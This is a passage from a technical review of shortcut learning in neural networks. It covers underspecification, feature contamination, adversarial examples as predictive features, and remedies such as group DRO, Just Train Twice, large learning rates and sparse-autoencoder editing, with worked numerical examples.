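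The shortcut's weight keeps rising towards half the shortcut's log-odds, which is 1.47 for p = 0.95. The shortcut matters less over time only because the core weight also grows, and it grows logarithmically. The shortcut's weight is 37% of the core weight at time 100, 18% at time 10,000 and 11% at time one million. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that this ratio falls as 1/ln t in all their tasks that lack a geometric skew.

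In the two-input task, this reliance is harmless if the shortcut only reverses, because the core weight is always larger. To cause errors, the shortcut must also grow, by a factor of about 5.7 at time 10,000.

To isolate the statistical skew in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each image, one with a shortcut that agreed with the label and one with a shortcut that contradicted it. They then repeated the agreeing copies until these outnumbered the contradicting copies ten to one. Repetition changes the average gradient but adds no new points to separate, so it creates no geometric skew. A fully connected network trained on digits and a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 both became more vulnerable to changes in the shortcut.

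*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) combines these ideas with gradient starvation, proposing that the classifier overfits the minority once the majority's training signal has faded. But this doesn't always happen. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) trained small models on token sequences and tested them on examples where the shortcut contradicted the label. One-layer models could get stuck on the shortcut, while two-layer models reached a generalisation rate of up to 77% even with a strongly imbalanced shortcut. The paper attributes this to examples that contradict the shortcut, which dominate the gradient once the model has fitted the majority. More imbalance therefore doesn't always mean more reliance on the shortcut. The outcome may depend on whether memorising the minority or learning the core feature is easier for the network.

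### Models that differ only on new data

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on test data resembling the training data. They trained 50 ResNet-50s on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A model's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on pixelated ones.

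However, all 50 models did badly on the pixelated images. The average drop was 56 points, and the choice of seed explains only a small part of it. D'Amour and colleagues note that changing the seed produces only some of the models that would fit equally well.

Another of their examples involves redundant features. Genetic risk scores are usually linear models, and many of the genetic variants they use are almost copies of one another. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores for eye pressure, each using a different representative from every group of similar variants. The scores performed about equally well on British participants in a large health study but varied much more on non-British participants. The rank correlation between a score's performance on the two groups was only 0.135. Picking one near-copy over another is harmless until the copies differ, which is also why the regression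 with two copies of one feature almost reversed its predictions.

Language models vary in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues trained five BERT models from scratch and fine-tuned each 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. The ratings correlated with human judgements at 0.87 to 0.90. The researchers also measured how strongly each model associated occupations with women or men. The correlation between those associations and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so some models had absorbed the stereotype much more than others.

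Larger models may vary less across seeds, at least in their ordinary predictions. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of language models trained from different seeds. The models diverged early in training, and only the larger ones later became more alike. The models agreed more on frequent words than on rare ones, and shortcuts are most likely to fail in rare cases. Many studies could not detect such variation because they used only one seed. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) cites a review of 85 language-processing papers, 24 of which used a single fixed seed.

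### Features that never predicted the target

Networks can also fail on new data because of features that were unrelated to the label in training. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Contamination*, trained new networks to reproduce the internal features of CLIP, which is unusually robust to changes in the data. The new networks matched CLIP on data like the training data, but on changed versions of ImageNet they closed only about half the robustness gap between standard models and CLIP. Zhang and colleagues argue that spurious correlations in CLIP's features can't explain this shortfall, because they should affect CLIP and the new networks alike.

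Their theory concerns a two-layer ReLU network whose inputs mix core features with background features. The core features have opposite signs in the two classes, while the background features are positive in both and independent of the label. During training, many hidden units come to respond almost only to one class. Since only examples that activate a unit change its incoming weights, each example of that class strengthens the unit's response to both the core features and the background. In a linear network, examples from the other class would cancel the effect on the background.

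A unit that combines core and background features does no harm while the background stays the same. But suppose the unit receives 0.5 from each, and the background's contribution then changes to −0.6. The total is now −0.1, so the unit outputs zero and the core features' contribution is lost. Zhang and colleagues prove that the network's loss approaches zero on familiar data but stays high when the background features turn negative.

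This failure is separate from shortcut learning and feature neglect, because the background does not predict the label and the network has not neglected the core features. There is limited evidence that this failure explains the CLIP result. Training the copies to match CLIP on familiar images does not determine what they do on other images, so underspecification could also explain the gap.

Nagarajan and colleagues report a similar failure in photographs of cats and dogs. Most of their training images had a blue tint and the rest had a green one, regardless of the animal. A ResNet's accuracy fell by roughly 20 points or more when every test image was green. They attribute the drop to a hidden correlation between the label and the difference between two colour channels. Feature contamination would predict some drop even without that correlation, so removing it and repeating the test would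 help decide between the explanations.

### Too much weight on poor predictors

Training can also make a model rely too much on features that carry little information. In *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, Leino, Black and colleagues (2018) call these features "weak". In their simulations, a few features separated the classes fairly well and many weak ones separated them only slightly. Logistic regression trained by stochastic gradient descent gave the weak features larger coefficients than the optimal classifier would. The excess shrank as the number of training examples grew. When most of the weak features pointed towards the same class, the model predicted that class too often.

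Scarce data make such errors likely. In the regression with independent features, fitting one more feature adds σ²/n to the expected error because of noise, where σ² is the noise variance and n is the number of examples. Fitting a feature with unit variance and a coefficient of 0.05 also reduces the error by 0.0025, so if the noise variance is 1, the feature is worth fitting only with more than 400 examples.

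Leino and colleagues tried removing the features with the least influence on the output. On one dataset of prostate samples, this raised accuracy from 52.7% to 90.2%. But the original model had predicted the larger class 47.3 percentage points too often, which equals its error rate, so essentially all its mistakes were wrong predictions of that class. A badly placed decision threshold would cause the same pattern, and correcting it might have recovered some of the accuracy without removing any features.

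Their synthetic dataset, which has two good features and 1,000 poor ones, also shows that poor predictors can be valuable together. By the standard formula for separating two Gaussian classes, the good features alone allow 76% accuracy, while all the features together allow almost 100%. The trained model reached 74.9%, and removing the least influential features left it at 74.8%. Combining the poor predictors properly would help more here than removing features.

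Suppressing weakly predictive features helps in other data. *Predicting with High Correlation Features* trained networks on coloured digits and then changed the colours. Existing methods fell from nearly 100% accuracy to near chance, while a penalty designed to suppress features with a low correlation to the label reached 96.9%. The researchers used the changed test set to decide when to stop training, which favours their method. The penalty also relies on the core feature being more predictive than the shortcut. In the example with a 95% shortcut and a 90% core feature, it would tend to suppress the core feature.

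### Faint features and adversarial attacks

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, showed that some adversarial attacks work by altering features that do predict the label. They changed each training image slightly so that a standard network would assign it to another class, then gave it that class's label. Nearly every image now looked mislabelled to a person. They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary ones.

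| Training data | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the last row, the visible object always indicated the wrong class, yet the network learned enough from the faint alterations to score well above the 10% expected by chance on CIFAR-10. Standard networks therefore do not ignore every feature that people would find faint.

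This is compatible with slow learning of low-amplitude features, because a pattern can be invisible to people and still have a large amplitude. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. If each ranges from 0 to 1 and changes by 8/255, a common limit in attacks, the total change has a length of about 1.7. Many small values can add up to a strong input, like the background pixels in the regression example.

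Fully using a low-amplitude feature makes a model more fragile. In the regression with two independent features of amplitudes 1 and 0.1, the best weights are 1 and 10. A change to the input of length 0.2 can shift this model's output by 2.0, which gives a squared error of 4.0. A model that used only the strong feature would have an average squared error of about 1.4 under the worst change of the same length. On unchanged inputs, the model using both features has an error of 0, and the model using only the strong one has an error of 1. Neglecting the weak feature is therefore a mistake on clean inputs but sensible if an attacker can make changes larger than the feature.

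*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) tested this in a simplified version of Elhage and colleagues' toy network, with 100 features and 20 dimensions. Thirty features had an amplitude of 6 and the other 70 an amplitude of 0.2. Training on attacked inputs made the network drop exactly those 70 features at all four sparsity levels tested. With ordinary training, it kept all 100 at the two highest sparsity levels. However, a feature counted as kept even if its weights were very small. The attacks were also several times larger than the largest value a low-amplitude feature could take, so a robust network would have gained little from keeping one.

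Predictive features explain only some adversarial attacks. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the main findings of Ilyas and colleagues, then tested whether attacks on one network also affected copies trained from other random seeds. Many of the smallest successful attacks did not, and Crawford and colleagues call these "bugs" because they exploit quirks of one set of weights. Larger attacks mostly changed features that the copies also used.

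*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) suggests that adversarial examples have another cause, which is that features share dimensions. In toy models, changing the amount of sharing changed the network's robustness, and training for robustness reduced the sharing. Elimadi's result suggests a link between the two explanations, since a network that drops its weak features has fewer features left to share dimensions.

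### When a faint feature helps, does nothing or hurts

We can add a second core feature to the earlier example, where the shortcut is right 95% of the time and the core feature is right 90% of the time. The new feature is faint but also right 90% of the time, with independent errors. The best predictor now follows the two core features when they agree and the shortcut when they don't. The table compares this predictor with one that ignores the faint feature.

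| Change in the data | Accuracy without the faint feature | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 98.1% |
| Shortcut becomes random | 50.0% | 90.0% |
| Faint feature becomes random | 95.0% | 92.5% |
| Both become random | 50.0% | 70.0% |

A network that neglects the faint feature loses 3.1 points on familiar data, which would be easy to miss, and 40 points when the shortcut fails. The faint feature helps most when it stays reliable and an easier feature does not. On familiar data, it helps if it adds information the other features lack and there are enough examples to estimate its weight.

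The faint feature adds nothing if it is an exact copy of the other core feature, provided both keep behaving the same way. It also doesn't improve accuracy if it is too unreliable to change a decision, though it could still improve the predicted probabilities. In this example, it is too unreliable when its predictivity is below 0.68, because the shortcut then outweighs the two core features combined.

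Using a faint feature hurts if its relation to the target breaks while the other features stay reliable, as in the table's third row. Collecting more data from the same source does not prevent this, and the compression theory of Marty and colleagues predicts that more data can lead a network to adopt a complex cue that fails elsewhere. Using a faint feature can also hurt even if its relation to the target never changes, when there are too few examples to estimate its weight or when noise or an attack in the new data is large compared with the feature's amplitude.

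## Which remedies make networks use weak features?

A remedy can stop a network from following a shortcut without making it use anything else. *Entangled by Design* (2026) tested two remedies on TabPFN, a pretrained model that predicts a number from a table of examples supplied with each query. One cut the measured reliance on the shortcut by 98.8% and the other by 62.4%, but the stronger remedy had the higher typical error on changed data (3.54 versus 3.18).

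Tests in which the shortcut reverses can also be misleading, because a network that has learned the opposite of the shortcut will pass them. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026), a paper on preference training, therefore also uses test data in which the shortcut carries no information, so any accuracy above chance has to come from other features.

### Remedies that use group labels

If every training example has a label for its shortcut as well as its class, one can divide the data into groups. Waterbirds has four, one for each combination of bird and background. Worst-group training, also called group DRO, replaces the average loss with the loss of the group that is doing worst. Sagawa and colleagues minimise

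$$\max_g\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big),$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group g. Their algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each step it draws an example, increases the weight of that example's group by a factor that grows with the loss, and rescales the weights to sum to one. It then takes a gradient step in proportion to the group's weight.

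Reweighting is simpler. It multiplies each example's loss by $n/n_g$ and minimises the average, so each of the 56 waterbirds on land gets a weight of about 86. This gives the groups equal total weight, which lowers the background's predictivity from 0.95 to 0.5, so the best predictor does not need it.

Sagawa and colleagues compared the methods over the same grid of penalties and stopping times, choosing settings by worst-group validation accuracy. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent.

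| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 63.7 | 47.8 | 66.4 |
| Reweighting | 88.0 | 83.3 | 64.8 |
| Worst-group training | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 |

Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 97.0% to 95.1% with reweighting and to 93.5% with worst-group training. On MultiNLI, reweighting appears to have overemphasised the rare groups to the detriment of the others.

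Worst-group training helps little if the network can fit every example. When the training loss is zero, the loss in the worst group is zero too, so the worst-group objective can't improve the network. With ordinary settings, worst-group training reached a worst-group accuracy of only 76.9% on Waterbirds and did no better than standard training on CelebA. Sagawa and colleagues had to raise the weight penalty on Waterbirds from 0.0001 to 1.0, which brought worst-group accuracy to 84.6%. Adding a term proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, to allow for overfitting in small groups, raised it to 90.5%. Training on the average loss with the same heavy penalty gave only 21.3%, so the penalty alone was not a remedy. It kept the network from fitting every example, and the objective determined which group lost accuracy.

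These methods increase use of the core feature. A network that ignored both bird and background could not exceed 50% accuracy in its worst group, so 91.4% has to come from using the bird. But Sagawa and colleagues did not vary how faintly the bird appeared, and a linear example suggests that reweighting only partly helps a low-amplitude feature. In this example, the label is ±1, one input is a shortcut of amplitude 1 that matches the label 95% of the time, and the other is an exact copy of the label at amplitude 0.1. Under squared loss and gradient flow, the weak input takes about 1,600 time units to supply 95% of its proper contribution. Weighting the groups equally cuts this to 300, the time the weak input would take alone, but a feature of amplitude 1 would take only 3.

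In this example, a heavy ridge penalty of 0.01 would also halve the weak input's contribution, even after reweighting. Halving it would not change the sign of a noiseless classifier's score, but it would matter for regression or when noise can mask the weak input.

### Just Train Twice

Labelling the shortcut in every example is expensive. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use the mistakes of one network to guess which examples need more weight:

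1. Train an ordinary network for a limited number of epochs, T.
2. Collect the training examples it gets wrong into an error set E.
3. Train a new network from the start, counting each example in E several times.

The second network minimises

$$\lambda_{\text{up}}\sum_{i\in E}\ell_i+\sum_{i\notin E}\ell_i.$$

The method assumes that the first network learns the shortcut before the core feature, so its early mistakes are mostly counterexamples to the shortcut. On Waterbirds, the error set included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but these birds made up only 19.1% of the set. It also included many waterbirds on water, because waterbirds are the rarer class. Removing the waterbirds on water from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, so part of the benefit comes from correcting the class imbalance.

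With the full error set, worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA. On Waterbirds, the method worked well when the first network was trained for 40 to 60 epochs and worse outside that range. If the first network stops too early, its errors are less informative, and if it trains for too long, it memorises the counterexamples and the error set empties.

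Finding the right T still requires group labels, though far fewer. When Liu and colleagues chose settings by average validation accuracy, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 62.5%, lower than with standard training. It reached 86.9% when they used 119 group-labelled validation images, but 76.0% with half as many.

The second network has to use the core feature to classify the extra counterexamples, unless it memorises them. The method could in principle also help when no feature is misleading. In the data that Lu and colleagues analysed, a network with a low learning rate learns the large signal and fails on examples that contain only the small one. The error set would include those examples. The method would not help with a weak feature that always appears with an equally reliable strong one, because the first network would make no mistakes for the second to learn from.

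### Large learning rates

Some changes to ordinary training need no labels for the shortcut. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, trained networks at a range of learning rates until each network classified every training example correctly. They then tested most of these networks on data in which the shortcut was unrelated to the label. The table, based on the paper's supplement, gives the lowest and highest test accuracy (%) across learning rates for three datasets, each with ten classes.

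| Dataset | Core feature | Shortcut | Fully connected | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double MNIST | Left digit | Right digit | 69.3–72.5 | 85.4–95.6 | 42.0–95.7 |
| Colored MNIST | Digit shape | Colour | 72.7–76.1 | 68.3–91.5 | 55.7–86.4 |
| MNIST-CIFAR | Photograph | Digit | 35.2–35.4 | 26.2–47.5 | 23.3–34.4 |

Accuracy generally rose with the learning rate until training became unstable. The shortcut was useless in these tests, so the gains reflect greater use of the core feature. The gains were large for ResNets but small for fully connected networks, and the learning rate made almost no difference to a fully connected network on MNIST-CIFAR. On CelebA, a pretrained transformer's worst-group accuracy rose only from 40.9% to 48.2%.

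Of the tests of these remedies, Double MNIST comes closest to testing a low-amplitude core feature. The shortcut digit is brighter than the core digit according to the dataset description, but dimmer according to a figure caption in the same paper. The experiment also had no version with equally bright digits, so although the improvement from 42.0% to 95.7% is encouraging, it doesn't isolate the effect of amplitude.

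Barsbey and colleagues attribute the effect to confident mistakes. A large learning rate makes the weights and scores grow quickly while the network still relies on the shortcut, so it misclassifies the counterexamples with high confidence. Suppose 2.5% of examples contradict the shortcut. With margins of +1 on the majority and −1 on the counterexamples, the counterexamples supply 7% of the training signal, based on the cross-entropy factors from the discussion of gradient starvation. With margins of +5 and −5, they supply 79%. The effect is similar to reweighting but does not require identifying the groups.

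The evidence for this mechanism is a correlation. Across learning rates, test accuracy was higher when counterexamples dominated the loss more strongly at some point in training. Puli and colleagues had suggested a different mechanism, in which large learning rates make margins more equal by keeping them from growing. Barsbey and colleagues found the opposite on Double MNIST, where the average losses of counterexamples and other examples were much closer at a low learning rate. The high rate matters mainly at the start of training. A ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 kept almost the full benefit when the rate dropped from 0.1 to 0.001 after about 1,000 steps.

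Tuning other settings worked slightly better on Double MNIST. ResNet-18 reached 96.4% accuracy with the best learning rate, 97.1% with the best weight decay and 96.6% with the best batch size. These settings gave the highest accuracy on the test data, so someone without data that break the correlation might not find them.

### Learned activation functions

Changing the activation function alters which functions a network learns easily. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* represents the activation as a line through about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trains a network with the activation fixed, and an outer loop adjusts the points to reduce the loss on validation data. Each round starts from new weights so the activation suits the task rather than one network.

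For the collages of digits and photographs, the method relied mostly on the validation data to identify the core feature. Both halves of each training image indicated the label, but in one validation set only the photograph did. The activation fitted to that set raised accuracy on photographs well above the ReLU network's 10%. Accuracy remained below that of a ReLU network trained on images in which only the photograph was informative, and the gain depended on early stopping.

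The method also improved predictions where no shortcut was involved. On 16 tabular datasets, fully connected networks usually did worse than decision trees, and learned activations closed the gap. They also helped networks predict a digit's value as a number, but gave almost no benefit in ordinary image classification. In the tabular and digit tasks, the better networks computed more complex functions, so the ReLU networks had probably failed to use complex features that the training data supported. None of these experiments varied a feature's amplitude.

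### Penalties that suppress the core feature

A penalty on the weights, meant to remove a shortcut, can instead increase a model's reliance on it. *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) studies linear models with a shortcut and core features, only some of which experts have identified. The L1 penalty, on absolute weights, and the L2 penalty, on squared weights, apply only to the shortcut and the unidentified core features.

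The penalties removed the shortcut when it was correlated only with the identified core features, because the model can get the same information from those features without a penalty. When the shortcut was correlated with an unidentified core feature, both penalties made the model depend more on the shortcut. An L1 penalty favours few nonzero weights, so the model may keep one shortcut in place of several core features.

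This result contradicts one of the paper's own propositions, which states that an L2 penalty never increases a shortcut's weight. A small example shows that the proposition is wrong. Let the target equal a core feature of variance 1, and let a shortcut of variance 1 have a correlation of 0.9 with it. Without a penalty, the weights are 1 and 0. With an L2 penalty of 0.1 they are

$$w_{\text{core}}=\frac{1.1-0.81}{1.21-0.81}=0.725,\qquad w_{\text{shortcut}}=\frac{0.09}{1.21-0.81}=0.225.$$

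The penalty suppressed the core feature and introduced the shortcut. The proof shows that weights shrink along the eigenvectors of the data, but the weight on an individual feature need not shrink. Bombari and Mondelli's analysis of ridge regression agrees with the example.

A fourth method, causal effect regularisation, succeeded in all three synthetic tasks. It penalises each feature in inverse proportion to an estimate of its causal effect. Hong and colleagues set that estimate to 0.001 for the shortcut and 1 for everything else, which made the shortcut's penalty 1,000 times as large and in effect told the method which feature to remove. On MultiNLI, penalties strong enough to reduce the shortcut also made predictions worse. The synthetic experiments standardised every input, which removes the differences in amplitude that would make an ordinary penalty penalise weak features more heavily.

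### Training several different models

If one network settles on the strongest feature, another might use a weaker one if training discourages it from copying the first. One way to do this is to train several models together and add a cost when their outputs respond to the same changes in the input:

$$L=\sum_k L(f_k)+\mu\sum_{j<k}\big(\nabla_x f_j\cdot\nabla_x f_k\big)^2.$$

In the earlier regression, two inputs carry the same feature at amplitudes 1 and 0.1. Two linear models with weights (1, 0) and (0, 10) fit perfectly, and their weights are orthogonal, so each model uses a different input. But the smallest orthogonal weights that fit perfectly are about (0.89, 1.09) and (1.09, −0.89), and both of these models still draw nearly all their output from the strong input. If both inputs have amplitude 1, the smallest pair is (1, 0) and (0, 1), so each model uses a different input. Requiring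 the models to differ therefore doesn't remove the advantage of amplitude unless the features are rescaled first.

Varying the starting weights is not enough either. In Shah and colleagues' noisy-slab task, every network in an ensemble of ten relied on the same linear feature. Yunis's method of blocking the strongest directions made networks use the photographs in MNIST-CIFAR more, but it somewhat lowered ordinary accuracy. Someone also has to choose among the resulting models, and *Predicting is not Understanding* reports that accuracy on familiar data is an unreliable way to do so.

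### Editing the activations

Another approach leaves the network's weights unchanged and removes the shortcut from its activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites activations as a larger set of units, most of them near zero for any input, and then reconstructs the original activations. In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026) trained one on the layer before the output. They set the 1% of units most correlated with the shortcut's presence to zero and passed the reconstruction to the unchanged last layer.

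The table shows worst-group accuracy, in per cent, with 25 and 200 labelled images per group. ISIC is a set of skin-lesion photographs in which the shortcut is a coloured patch, as in Le and colleagues' test. Subsampling means training on equal numbers of images from each group.

| Dataset and network | No remedy | Editing, 25 / 200 | Last-layer retraining, 25 / 200 | Subsampling, 25 / 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
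| ISIC, AlexNet | 38.6 | 52.8 / 58.9 | 47.0 / 66.1 | 45.2 / 66.5 |
| ISIC, ResNet-50 | 33.5 | 74.9 / 74.8 | 20.6 / 73.0 | 27.7 / 58.1 |
| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 20.2 | 41.2 / 50.3 | 58.4 / 57.0 | 53.1 / 72.1 |
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 67.9 | 83.3 / 83.6 | 78.4 / 83.4 | 59.0 / 76.2 |

Editing was clearly best for ResNet-50 when labels were scarce, and it worked about as well with labels from only one class. It was worse than both alternatives for AlexNet on Waterbirds. With 200 labels per group, the other methods matched or outperformed editing in most cases.

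Editing reduces the network's use of the shortcut but doesn't increase the last layer's weight on any other feature. This can be enough for classification, because even a small contribution from the core feature can determine the predicted class once the shortcut is removed. It would not be enough for regression, where the size of the output matters. In the example with two copies, deleting the strong input's contribution leaves a prediction of about 0.01z when the target is z. Editing also can't help if earlier layers never computed the core feature. Ahsan and colleagues did not test editing with a low-amplitude core feature.

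Accuracy on Waterbirds stayed level until Ahsan and colleagues had muted over 70% of the autoencoder's units. They take this as a sign that the autoencoder separates shortcut from core features, but it could also mean that most units had little effect on the answer. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It compared benchmark scores with how well autoencoders recovered known features in synthetic data. For a benchmark based on removing spurious correlations, the relationship was positive when the test edited up to 20 units but strongly negative (−0.61) when it edited 500.

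### Comparisons under the same conditions

Results from different papers are hard to compare because the baselines vary. In the studies described here, the worst-group accuracy of baseline ResNet-50s on Waterbirds ranged from 60.0% to 74.9%. Just Train Twice reached 86.7% in its original paper but 71.7% in Puli and colleagues' runs. Even so, *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) and *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) both took baseline results from earlier publications instead of rerunning the methods.

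The amount of data can also matter more than the remedy. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) compared networks on a version of Colored MNIST. With 500 examples each, a network trained the standard way was 13 points less accurate than one that saw only grey digits. With 2,000 examples, the gap was 3 points. Invariant risk minimisation, which looks for a predictor that works in every training environment, closed only 3 of the 13 points at 500 examples.

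The most relevant recent comparison is by Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They reimplemented five methods and tested them on synthetic and real images with little data and very few counterexamples, including in the validation set. Two were worst-group training and last-layer retraining, which *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023) describes as giving similar results when group-balanced data are available. The other three use methods for explaining a network's decisions:

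- P-ClArC finds the direction in the activations that indicates the shortcut and removes it.
- RR-ClArC fine-tunes the network with a penalty on its sensitivity to that direction.
- Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) generates altered images that would change the network's answer and adds them to the training data.

The explanation-based methods generally did better, and CFKD improved results most consistently. This finding needs independent confirmation because Bender helped develop CFKD. Delzer and Bender applied worst-group training to a network that had already learned the shortcut, whereas Sagawa and colleagues used it from the start.

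More generally, tuning became unreliable when the validation set had few counterexamples. Clustering heatmaps of the network's decisions to find the groups automatically also worked poorly when features were complex or the imbalance was severe. Published results that rely on well-balanced validation data may therefore overstate what a hospital with a small, biased dataset could achieve.

The methods also differ in how they affect the core feature. CFKD can add examples whose labels only the core feature predicts, so learning that feature lowers the training loss. P-ClArC only removes information, and may remove some of the core feature too. If the core and shortcut directions have a cosine similarity of 0.9, removing the shortcut direction leaves 44% of the core direction's length. Delzer and Bender varied the complexity of the core and shortcut features, but did not vary the core feature's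 amplitude separately from its predictivity.

### Why training data alone may not be enough

Suppose two features both match the label in every training example. In one possible world, the first feature remains reliable after training and the second does not. In another, the reverse is true. The training data are identical in both worlds, so any training method will produce the same model, or the same distribution of models if it uses randomness. On new two-class examples where the features disagree, an answer that is right in one world is wrong in the other. The model's expected accuracies therefore satisfy

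$$\text{accuracy in world A}+\text{accuracy in world B}=1.$$

No penalty, optimiser or architecture can change this sum. A method that favours complex features will do well when the core feature is more complex than the shortcut and badly when it is simpler. Amplitude doesn't distinguish core features from shortcuts either, since a shortcut can also be faint, such as a barely visible watermark.

The argument doesn't apply when the training data contain counterexamples to the shortcut and the core feature predicts the label perfectly, as in Puli and colleagues' linear task. But in Colored MNIST, the learner needs information that the pooled data don't contain.

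That information can take several forms, each of which rules out one of the possible worlds. Group labels identify the correlation to ignore. Data from several environments can show that a feature's reliability varies, if the environments differ in the relevant way. Experts may know that a hospital's marker can't cause pneumonia, and researchers can edit an image to change one feature without changing the label.

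A few labelled examples from the new setting can also be enough if one of the available models already uses the weak feature. Suppose another model uses the strong feature, and the weak feature is right in 90% of the new cases where the two models disagree. Labelling five of these cases and picking the model that is right more often will select the weak-feature model 99% of the time. But if every available model relies on the strong feature, there will be no disagreements to label.
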